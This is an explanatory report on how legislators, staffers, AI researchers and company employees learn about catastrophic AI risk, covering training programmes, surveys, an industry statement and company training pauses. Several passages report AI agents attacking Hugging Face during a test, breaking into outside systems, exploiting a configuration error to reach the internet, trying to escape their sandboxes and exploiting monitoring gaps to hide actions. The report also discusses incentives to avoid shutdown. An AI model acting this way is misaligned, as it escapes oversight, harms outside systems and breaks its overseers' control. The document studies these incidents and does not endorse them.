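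Officials also need to know how easily an attacker could try again after failing. A criminal can send 10,000 scam messages for almost nothing, so a 2% success rate would produce about 200 victims. Someone attempting a biological attack might spend months and a lot of money on each try, and might be caught after the first. A model may also be unsafe even if it never succeeds in testing. If it fails in all of 100 independent attempts, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its true success rate is below about 3%.

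Neither the Center for AI Policy's announcement nor Nickel's article gives a success rate for anything the audience saw. At the House session, however, Garbarino chose his own question, which protected against selective examples because the presenters could not have prepared the answer. Letting officials choose the question works well with a chatbot that replies in seconds, but it works badly for rare behaviour or tests that take days, where officials have to rely on figures.

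### Stanford's boot camp

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has run a three-day course for congressional staff every August since 2022. HAI's page for applicants, *Congressional Boot Camp on AI*, invites mid- to senior-level staff interested in technology policy. One version of the page excluded temporary congressional fellows because Stanford had designed the course for permanent staff. Stanford pays for flights, accommodation and meals, and everyone who finishes gets a certificate.

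Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the booklet for the August 2026 course, lists 15 main sessions with about 15.5 hours of teaching. The subjects include data, computer chips, healthcare, robotics, schools, energy, law and national security. Staffers also visited a robotics centre and a national laboratory. At one dinner they heard Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state.

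None of the session titles mentions catastrophic risk. A session called "Mitigating Risk" used driverless vehicles and autonomous aircraft as examples and discussed problems such as biased data and changing conditions. A session on AI agents came closer to loss of control, since its description mentions security vulnerabilities and the "delegation of control" to machines. The four sessions on risk, agents, governance and national security lasted four and a half hours in total and also covered many other subjects.

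A syllabus like this can still help staff judge catastrophic risk later. A staffer who understands what chips and data contribute to a model can ask better questions about a bill to restrict either. The 2025 course had a 45-minute introduction to neural networks and other basic concepts by the AI scientist Peter Norvig, but the 2026 agenda has no equivalent. That is a loss for beginners, who may not follow warnings about scheming until they know how engineers build a model.

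Stanford HAI's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025), required under House ethics rules, lists about $1,700 in costs for one staffer ($719 for flights, $576 for lodging, $322 for meals and $85 for ground transport). It doesn't include the cost of the teaching. The form's course description includes a three-hour simulation of a National Security Council meeting, but the detailed agenda in the same filing doesn't list one.

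The course is small, with about 120 congressional staffers attending in five years, or 1% of the roughly 12,000 aides in Congress. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* (2024) uses travel disclosures to count 24 attendees in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, split almost evenly between the parties. Stanford HAI puts the 2023 figure at 28. The House sent 15 staffers in 2025, and the 2026 booklet has biographies of 24 from both chambers. Many of the attendees hold influential jobs. The 2026 group included advisers on AI to senators from both parties and the chief clerk of the Senate Appropriations Committee. One of them, a policy counsel to Senator Josh Hawley, said in his biography that he was especially interested in AI alignment and control.

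Stanford doesn't appear to have published any evaluation of what staffers learn, and a certificate shows only that a staffer completed the course. Institute staff already lead a discussion of the main ideas at breakfast on the second and third days, so they could easily add a short test.

Other universities have offered similar training. Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024) reports that experts from Johns Hopkins University met about 50 congressional staffers in Washington in July 2024 to discuss national security, ethics and the government's use of AI. Princeton held sessions in May and June that year for staff from Congress and federal agencies.

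### Who pays for the lessons

The disclosure form names Stanford University as the only sponsor of the 2025 trip. Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, a summary of a press report, says that most of the money for 2023 came from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity. Industry takes part mainly through the speakers. In 2025 they included OpenAI's chief financial officer and the heads of AI policy at Google and at Andreessen Horowitz, a technology investment firm. John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, spoke at the end of the 2026 course, though he is also a former president of Stanford.

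Staffers can learn a lot about AI companies from the people who run them, and at Stanford they also heard from academics with no product to sell. Some other trips are much less balanced. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) describes tours organised by the Innovative Future Collective, a non-profit whose advisory committee is dominated by corporate interests. Over about a year, the non-profit took senior aides to see companies such as Meta, Amazon and the defence contractors Palantir and Anduril, in cities including San Francisco and London.

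The group says it lets lawmakers see AI's capabilities directly. It calls the trips educational and told Sludge that it does no advocacy. It doesn't disclose its donors, but Sludge's July follow-up found that Google and Amazon list it among the political and policy organisations they fund. The participants included committee lawyers and chiefs of staff who oversee AI legislation, and executives responsible for the companies' policy work briefed them. An aide may learn how a product works on such a visit, but the hosts have little reason to arrange a session on why someone might want to restrict it.

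Privately paid congressional trips on AI multiplied after ChatGPT's release. LegiStorm's *Privately financed travel increasingly focused on AI* (2024) counted 24 trips that listed AI as a purpose in 2022, about 80 in 2023 and 89 in roughly the first half of 2024. Sponsors spent nearly $500,000 on the 2024 trips, more than three times the total for all of 2023.

### Horizon's fellows

A course can give an aide some background, but an office that has to review a bill at short notice needs someone who already understands the subject. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022, pays specialists in AI and biotechnology to work full-time in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks in Washington. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund technical fellows in Congress.

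Horizon chooses its fellows through written questions, interviews and short paid work tests, according to a notice on the job site Rise. It trains them in policy work, helps them find a host and then pays them for one or two years, according to Rutgers University. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists base salaries of $78,000 a year for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, plus $20,000 in stipends for benefits and professional development. A federal law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, allows outside organisations to pay people who work in government in this way.

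According to the notice for the 2026 group, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, new fellows will join more than 85 other fellows and alumni. Founders Pledge's charity recommendation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, lists more than 50 placements, possibly because it is older. Past hosts include the Departments of Commerce and State, the Senate Commerce Committee and the House committee on competition with China. Horizon says all its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy or public service, or to graduate study. This suggests the programme is a good way into government, though applicants probably wanted that career already.

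The best account of the fellows' work is Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow. At least two fellows attended the closed forum in September 2023 where senators questioned technology executives and researchers. Horizon's main funder wrote on a web page that fellows would help with "drafting legislation" and educate members and colleagues about technology.

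Tracing a particular law or clause to a fellow is much harder. A fellow with the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes several provisions on AI research, and the committee later hired that person full-time. Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with his plan to license advanced AI developers. Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator decided policy himself and senior aides supervised the fellow.

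### The 2023 dispute over funders

The funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It has also helped pay for RAND's American crisis games. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon and set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. Open Philanthropy also gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. An Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board.

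Critics raised concerns about conflicts of interest, disclosure and the funder's priorities. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Two AI researchers, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, objected to the funder's priorities because they feared that speculative disasters would distract Congress from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Venkatasubramanian thought that Congress might address technology only once, so it was important to choose the right subject. Raji also argued that a licensing system would protect the few companies large enough to comply with it, including OpenAI and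 Anthropic.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, answered that the fellowship does not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. He said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but he did not answer when Politico asked how much of its money still came from there. Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine said the organization had never played an active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. Levine denied that money was the motive and argued that rules for frontier models would impose costs on the largest companies and so help smaller competitors. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

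A document from August 2022 makes the answer about screening less convincing. In it, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology’s long-term impacts", but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. Applicants may have inferred that an interest in catastrophic risk would help them, even if Horizon never required it. The wording was no longer on Horizon's page about the fellowship when Politico published its article.

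Some of the criticism went further than the evidence. Stretton said that the AI industry was inserting its own staffers into Congress. One fellow had come directly from OpenAI, but a philanthropic foundation paid the salaries, and a donor who fears AI has different interests from a company that sells it. Lazzaro (2023), in Fortune, described the influence as covert. Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website, although a visitor to a senator's office would not necessarily have known who paid the fellow they met.

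Stretton's and Skaggs's concerns apply even if everyone acts in good faith. A fellow can give honest advice and still bring one view of which risks deserve attention, because people apply to programmes that share their interests. Disclosure would help an office allow for this, but the office would still lack the permanent experts that Zwetsloot, in his defence, said offices need to avoid being overpowered by corporate lobbyists. He said he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary.

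Tax records partly show who funds Horizon. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another 46% came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from donors they don't have to name, so any one person could have given more than the records show. Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs.

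The argument has continued under President Trump. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* connects Horizon with support for limits on advanced chip exports to China. Many national-security conservatives also favour those limits, so a fellow who argues for them may be following the views of a funder, the senator or both.

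### Cost, reach and evidence

| | Demonstration | Short course | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | House session on jailbroken AI | Stanford boot camp | Horizon Fellowship |
| Duration | One afternoon | Three days | One to two years |
| Known cost | No published figure | About $1,700 per staffer, without teaching | $98,000 to at least $210,000 per fellow per year |
| Reach | All House members invited | 24 to 32 staffers in most years | More than 85 fellows and alumni |
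| Published evidence | Members' comments to reporters | Attendance | Host offices and later jobs |

A mid-level Horizon fellow costs about $150,000 a year, enough to cover the travel costs of 88 staffers at Stanford's three-day boot camp. This comparison makes the boot camp look like better value than it is, because it leaves out the cost of the professors' time, and because a fellow is available all year to answer an office's questions as they come up.

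At Stanford, staffers learn about AI themselves and take that knowledge with them when they move to another office. Fellows, by contrast, already know the technology and learn how government works, while their colleagues learn about AI only if they ask. An office may come to depend on its fellow and be no better informed after the fellow leaves, unless it hires them, as the Senate Commerce Committee did.

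Demonstrations reach legislators, who rarely have three days to spare. Their effect is also the easiest to overestimate, because reporters collect legislators' reactions within minutes. August Pfluger, a Republican from Texas, called what he had seen in April "really scary". An interview a few months later could have shown whether he still thought so, and whether he could explain which of the models' answers were dangerous and which were only shocking.

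## How AI researchers and company staff respond to the arguments

AI researchers can judge for themselves whether a model's instructions for making a bomb are any good, while a member of Congress watching the same demonstration has to ask a researcher. Researchers still disagree widely about catastrophic risk. Many advocates think the sceptical researchers have never studied the arguments, but many of those sceptics say they have heard the arguments and found them weak.

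### Gates's interviews in 2022

In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates of Stanford University interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates chose 92 of them from researchers who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021, and found the other five through informal recommendations. In each 40- to 60-minute interview, Gates presented some arguments for worrying about advanced AI and then discussed them with the researcher (*Predicting research interest in AI alignment*).

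The invitation email didn't mention AI safety, which helped avoid a sample of people who already cared about it. But few researchers replied, and Gates thinks this biased the sample towards friendly people, who may also be more willing to agree with an interviewer.

Two arguments were central. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down, because a system can't achieve its goal once it is off. This is an example of what specialists call instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals can give a system the same reasons to protect itself and gather resources.

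The researchers were split on both arguments. Some thought engineers would solve alignment problems in the normal course of developing AI, or would catch them in testing before release. Others said nobody would give a system an objective that created such incentives, that people have alignment problems too, or that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. About 22% thought humanity would never build advanced AI. Many assumed governments or the leading companies would keep things under control. Some of those who didn't want to work on alignment said they would first need to see examples of the problem in existing systems.

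Five to six months later, 51% of the researchers told Gates that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These are high figures for a single conversation. However, Gates had also made the case for concern in the interviews, so some researchers likely gave the answers they thought Gates wanted. The lasting effect could also have been less concern, for example if a researcher had worked out why an argument failed. Gates also had no comparison group.

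The results are now mainly of historical interest. Only about a third of the researchers who expected advanced AI thought it might arrive within 50 years, and none of them had seen an AI agent work for hours on its own.

### Which readings researchers liked

Gates also worked with Collin Burns to test introductory readings in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, a pilot study from about the same time. In it, 28 researchers rated how much they liked each text, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The researchers' favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, followed by a talk by Gates and an article by Sam Bowman. Joe Carlsmith's report on existential risk came last, just below an essay by Ajeya Cotra, although both were popular with people already concerned about AI.

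The researchers wanted evidence from experiments and preferred to hear from other AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Gates and Burns concluded that the field needed more short, technical introductions written by machine-learning researchers for their colleagues.

Readers who commented on the study suggested that researchers may have liked Steinhardt's posts because they hardly discuss existential risk, so researchers could enjoy them without accepting anything controversial. The other texts may have been less popular because of their content rather than their presentation. Gates and Burns hadn't asked whether a text changed anyone's mind, so their ratings can't settle this. One commenter proposed swapping the authors' names to test how much a text's appeal depended on the writer's status, but Gates didn't expect to have the money or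 time.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

Severin Field surveyed experts to find out how much they know about AI safety in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written conference papers, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

Many of these experts were unfamiliar with basic safety concepts.

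| Concept | What it means | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that are more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals leading AI systems to seek the same things, such as survival | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

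Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with some ordinary machine-learning concepts. For example, 41% knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a way of modelling how variables depend on one another. AI research is so specialised that experts often don't know the terms used in neighbouring fields.

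Respondents who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers about whether the risks are overstated.

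Field's correlation can't show that scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, as he suggests it may. Most of the safety researchers in his sample had taken part in a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety, the same programme that supported his study. They had probably been worried about AI before they applied, and then learned the vocabulary through their work. Similarly, people who know astrological terms are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, but this doesn't mean that learning the terms would persuade a sceptic.

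To test cause and effect more directly, Field also randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts. Three argued that AI or other technology could be very dangerous, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result suggests that five minutes of reading won't make many sceptical experts worried.

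Among the experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Concern in AI Impacts' surveys rose between 2023 and December 2024, and most researchers in the newer survey reported by Sandle favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers had seen AI improve a great deal in the meantime, so arguments alone can't explain the difference. Each survey also reached different people, so it is impossible to say how many individuals changed their minds.

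### The sceptics' strongest case

Many sceptics know the arguments and reject them, which is the best reply to Field's explanation. Gates spent most of an hour with each researcher, explaining the arguments sympathetically and answering questions, and the researchers still disagreed. In Field's survey, 29% of the respondents who knew about instrumental convergence still expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued about AI risk in public for years and puts the chance of catastrophe at effectively zero.

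These sceptics can say that instrumental convergence is a deduction about an imagined machine. A machine that pursues one goal as effectively as it can has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, but we can't tell by reasoning alone whether engineers will build anything like that machine. One of Field's respondents wrote that language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". If that is right, the deduction could be valid and still not apply to language models.

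Sceptics also distrust forecasts that extend a trend far into the future. Another respondent pointed out that if transistors kept shrinking at their historical rate, they would eventually be smaller than the laws of physics allow. On this view, a sceptic who has never heard of scalable oversight is unfamiliar with part of a theory rather than with a fact about the world. The safety researchers in Field's sample were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts than their colleagues, so a sceptic could argue that it is the safety researchers who need to learn more.

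Events have weakened parts of this case. While trying to do well on a test, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 took many harmful steps that nobody had asked for. That incident makes it hard to maintain that systems built on language models can't pursue objectives in dangerous ways. The 42% of Field's respondents who thought artificial general intelligence was too far away to worry about would also have to account for how quickly AI has improved since.

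But sceptics can accept all this and still doubt that a catastrophe is likely. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own. A sceptic can attribute the incident to a poorly sealed test environment, a kind of fault engineers are used to fixing. The disagreement is then about whether such fixes will keep working as AI systems become more capable. It is narrower than the one Gates found in 2022, and evidence from real systems can help to resolve it.

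### Courses for people entering the field

People who want to work on AI safety can study the arguments for much longer than Gates's interviewees did. BlueDot Impact, a London-based non-profit, runs some of the best-known courses. Its original alignment course used a curriculum by the researcher Richard Ngo. The course began with how machine learning works and why a trained system might pursue the wrong goal, then covered possible technical solutions, governance and careers. Participants read the material at home and met online every week in small groups for discussions led by a facilitator.

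This format lets learners raise an objection one week and return to it the next. Its effect on their beliefs is hard to measure, because most people who apply for a course on AI safety already think the subject is important. Those who finish are probably even more committed, since participants who find the arguments unconvincing have less reason to continue.

Graduates' later careers are also hard to interpret. Suppose that 35 out of 100 graduates go on to work in AI safety, but 25 of them would have done so without the course. The course would be responsible for ten careers, so reporting 35 would exaggerate its effect. A fairer test would compare applicants who narrowly got a place with those who narrowly missed one.

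Even a good estimate of the effect on careers wouldn't show whether participants had become better at judging the arguments. A software engineer might finish the course, decide for good reasons that the risk is small, and return to her old job. She would count as a failure in the career figures, though she may have learned as much as anyone in her group.

### What company staff say they have learned

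Employees of the leading AI companies can test new models before outsiders see them, read incident reviews and hear their colleagues' doubts. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The tools would make it possible to slow down AI research done by AI systems if that ever becomes necessary.

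A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employs 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

Seventy signatories added comments, and several said they were surprised by what they saw at work. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". His colleague Stephanie Chan wrote that it kept surprising her, however often she revised her predictions. Alex Cloud of Anthropic had written his own code a year earlier, but now instructs the company's model, Claude, to run his experiments. Dawn Song of Meta cited tests in which AI agents found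 and exploited weaknesses in real software.

These comments are first-hand evidence that some insiders had changed their expectations about the speed of progress. They are weaker evidence of how insiders viewed catastrophic risk, because none of the commenters gives a probability of catastrophe before or after the surprise. Only one of the 70, who worked at Meta, mentioned the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had disclosed shortly before. OpenAI's employees may have had legal or personal reasons to avoid the subject.

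The signatures are even weaker evidence of changed beliefs. Many signatories had worried about AI for years, and some had written the arguments others were asked to consider. Carlsmith, whose report came last in Gates and Burns' study, now works at Anthropic. He and Bowman both signed the statement. AI companies hired many people who were already concerned, which partly explains the concern among their staff. Nobody has published a survey of the employees who didn't sign.

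The signatories also held very different views. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, warned that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of slowing down later, rather than a pause.

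Some signatories wanted to find out what their colleagues thought. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that everyone else sees a possible need for coordination. An engineer who worries about the pace of AI development may keep quiet if she thinks she is alone. She learns nothing new about AI from seeing that more than 1,100 people have signed, but she may be more willing to object at a meeting. Jacob Coxon, who signed in July, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned the public about AI.

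### Amodei's change of mind

Amodei went further than the statement in September. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that he had concluded from the Hugging Face attack that a more capable group of agents, behaving just as badly, could have caused a catastrophe.

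He said he had rejected the idea of a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way, so a pause would have given researchers little to study. He compared studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

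Amodei's essay shows a change in beliefs more clearly than a signature does, because he states his old view, his new one and the evidence that changed his mind. He also makes a prediction that others can check. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similarly bad aims could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of infected computers. However, he had been working on AI risks since 2016, so his essay doesn't show how a sceptic would respond to the same evidence. He mainly changed his view of how urgent the danger was and whether a slowdown would help.

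Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states such as China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take without slowing down.

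Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to let in evaluators as well. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", but later said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Both men could agree with Amodei in public without giving up much.

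*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, praises the companies for letting evaluators in but says they weren't giving them the promised level of fully employee-like access. Companies have trade secrets to protect, and Mowshowitz thinks they discovered how expensive and annoying such access would be.

### Reputation, investors and regulators

Amodei published his essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that the company had confidentially submitted a draft of the necessary documents to US regulators. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing for the sale, while others thought it didn't go nearly far enough.

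The timing doesn't show whether Amodei was sincere. The marketing explanation has some merit, since a warning that AI is extraordinarily powerful also advertises the product. But a company seeking investment takes a risk by telling investors it should grow more slowly.

Amodei is open about using reputation to influence other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If this works as he says, it can make companies safer without changing their executives' beliefs about risk. Outsiders who see a company adopt the practice therefore can't tell whether its leaders have become more worried about AI or about losing engineers.

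Regulation was another motive. Nolan reports that before the July statement, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another. On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to coordinate and slow down, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Executives who expect government limits have good reason to propose their own first. Some employees were uneasy about this. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he opposes regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

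### The training pauses

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are better evidence than published essays that the companies' leaders took the incidents seriously, because stopping work costs a company more. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber-security evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

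OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause the company barred internet access, tightened security and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed. In the same exercise, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, and updated versions came out after OpenAI reported it. Training resumed on 1 October.

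The company learned something about its defences, because it found and repaired specific faults. The repairs don't show that it learned why its models try to escape, or how to train models that don't. They also don't show whether staff thought the September incident was a minor error or an early sign of catastrophe, because stronger defences would have been a sensible response in either case.

OpenAI also still depended on outsiders to find some of its mistakes. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

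The pauses would have been more informative if the companies had decided beforehand what would start and end them. Outsiders could then have seen whether executives kept to a rule when doing so hurt the business. OpenAI chose the length of its own pause and announced three weeks after the event that training had resumed, so outsiders could only judge the decision afterwards.

### How competition gets in the way of understanding

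Because AI companies are competing, neither racing ahead nor calling for a slowdown reliably shows how large an executive thinks the risk is. An executive might think the risk is high but continue at full speed, because stopping alone would hand the lead to a less careful rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An executive who thinks the risk is small can also call for a joint slowdown, knowing that it probably won't happen.

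About 20 of the 70 comments on the July statement mention a race or competitive pressure. Some describe how this pressure affects what companies learn about their own models. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to "sprint" to prevent new risks every few months. His colleague Grace Atwood wrote that safety gets brief attention after something goes wrong, and then everyone returns to the race. A team under this pressure will test for the dangers it already knows, because it has to finish before the release date, and will have little time to investigate strange model behaviour that didn't break anything.

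Money can also affect which explanation of a strange result people prefer. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model sometimes hides its mistakes. If she reports a flaw in the test, the release goes ahead and her shares keep their value. If she reports a flaw in the model, she may delay the release and will have to defend her conclusion to colleagues who have worked on the model for a year. She can be honest and still scrutinize the second explanation more than the first. According to Quartz, Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap" in a January 2026 essay.

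Outside evaluators could help with this, because their income doesn't depend on the release date. They would need enough access to examine both training and finished models, and the freedom to publish what they find. Amodei now wants legislation to require such evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He still opposes stopping development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

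Many of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 assumed that the leading companies would deal with the dangers. In 2026, more than a thousand employees of those companies said publicly that the world lacked the tools to slow AI down, and asked a government for help.

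## A one-hour talk and an eight-week debate: measured changes in risk estimates

Researchers have rarely asked the same people to estimate the risk from AI before and after hearing the arguments, but two studies did. At Harvard University in March 2026, members of the public listened to a worried speaker for about an hour, and a third of them raised their estimates. In the spring of 2023, sceptics and worried specialists debated the risk for eight weeks. At the end, the two groups' typical estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100.

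### The Harvard event

Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence whose title is its conclusion. He summarised the case for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections beforehand from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models may be better able to interpret human goals and values than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human data.

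About 180 people came, and 89 completed the anonymous questionnaire before and after the event. For the main question, Kestin and Soares adapted AI Impacts' wording about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. They also asked respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. This probably raised the estimates, because anyone who expected governments to step in had to ignore that expectation.

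The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer after the event, 6 a lower one and 54 the same. A split of 29 to 6 would be very rare if rises and falls were equally likely, so chance is a poor explanation.

### Why the median jumped

Attendees chose one of seven bands, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its band. The median is the middle answer, here the 45th of 89 ranked from lowest to highest, so it can only stay the same or jump to another midpoint.

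Suppose 42 of the 89 people choose 60% or more before a talk and 45 do so afterwards. The middle person is now in the 60–80% band, so the median rises from 50% to 70%. But only three people have moved, and if each went up one band, the mean rises by 3 × 20 / 89, or about 0.7 percentage points.

The mean rose by 6.4 points at Harvard because more than three people switched bands. The mean is the better guide to the size of the change, though the bands distort it too. A move from 59% to 61% counts as a 20-point rise, while a move from 41% to 59% counts as no change. The number of people who switched bands is also useful, because about 61% of the audience stayed in the same one.

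### Newcomers and self-described experts

The less people had known about the subject, the more their estimates rose.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
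| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

In this audience, familiarity with the arguments had no significant relationship with people's risk estimates before the event. Afterwards, the less familiar groups tended to give higher estimates than the more familiar ones, so the newcomers were not just catching up with better-informed people.

Only two experts lowered their estimates, which Kestin and Soares accept is weak evidence of a trend. They suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with Kestin's objections. The eight experts who didn't change their estimates may have already heard the arguments and taken them into account.

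The order of the questions may also explain part of the pattern, because attendees rated their earlier familiarity only after the event. The more the talk surprised them, the less they may have thought they knew beforehand.

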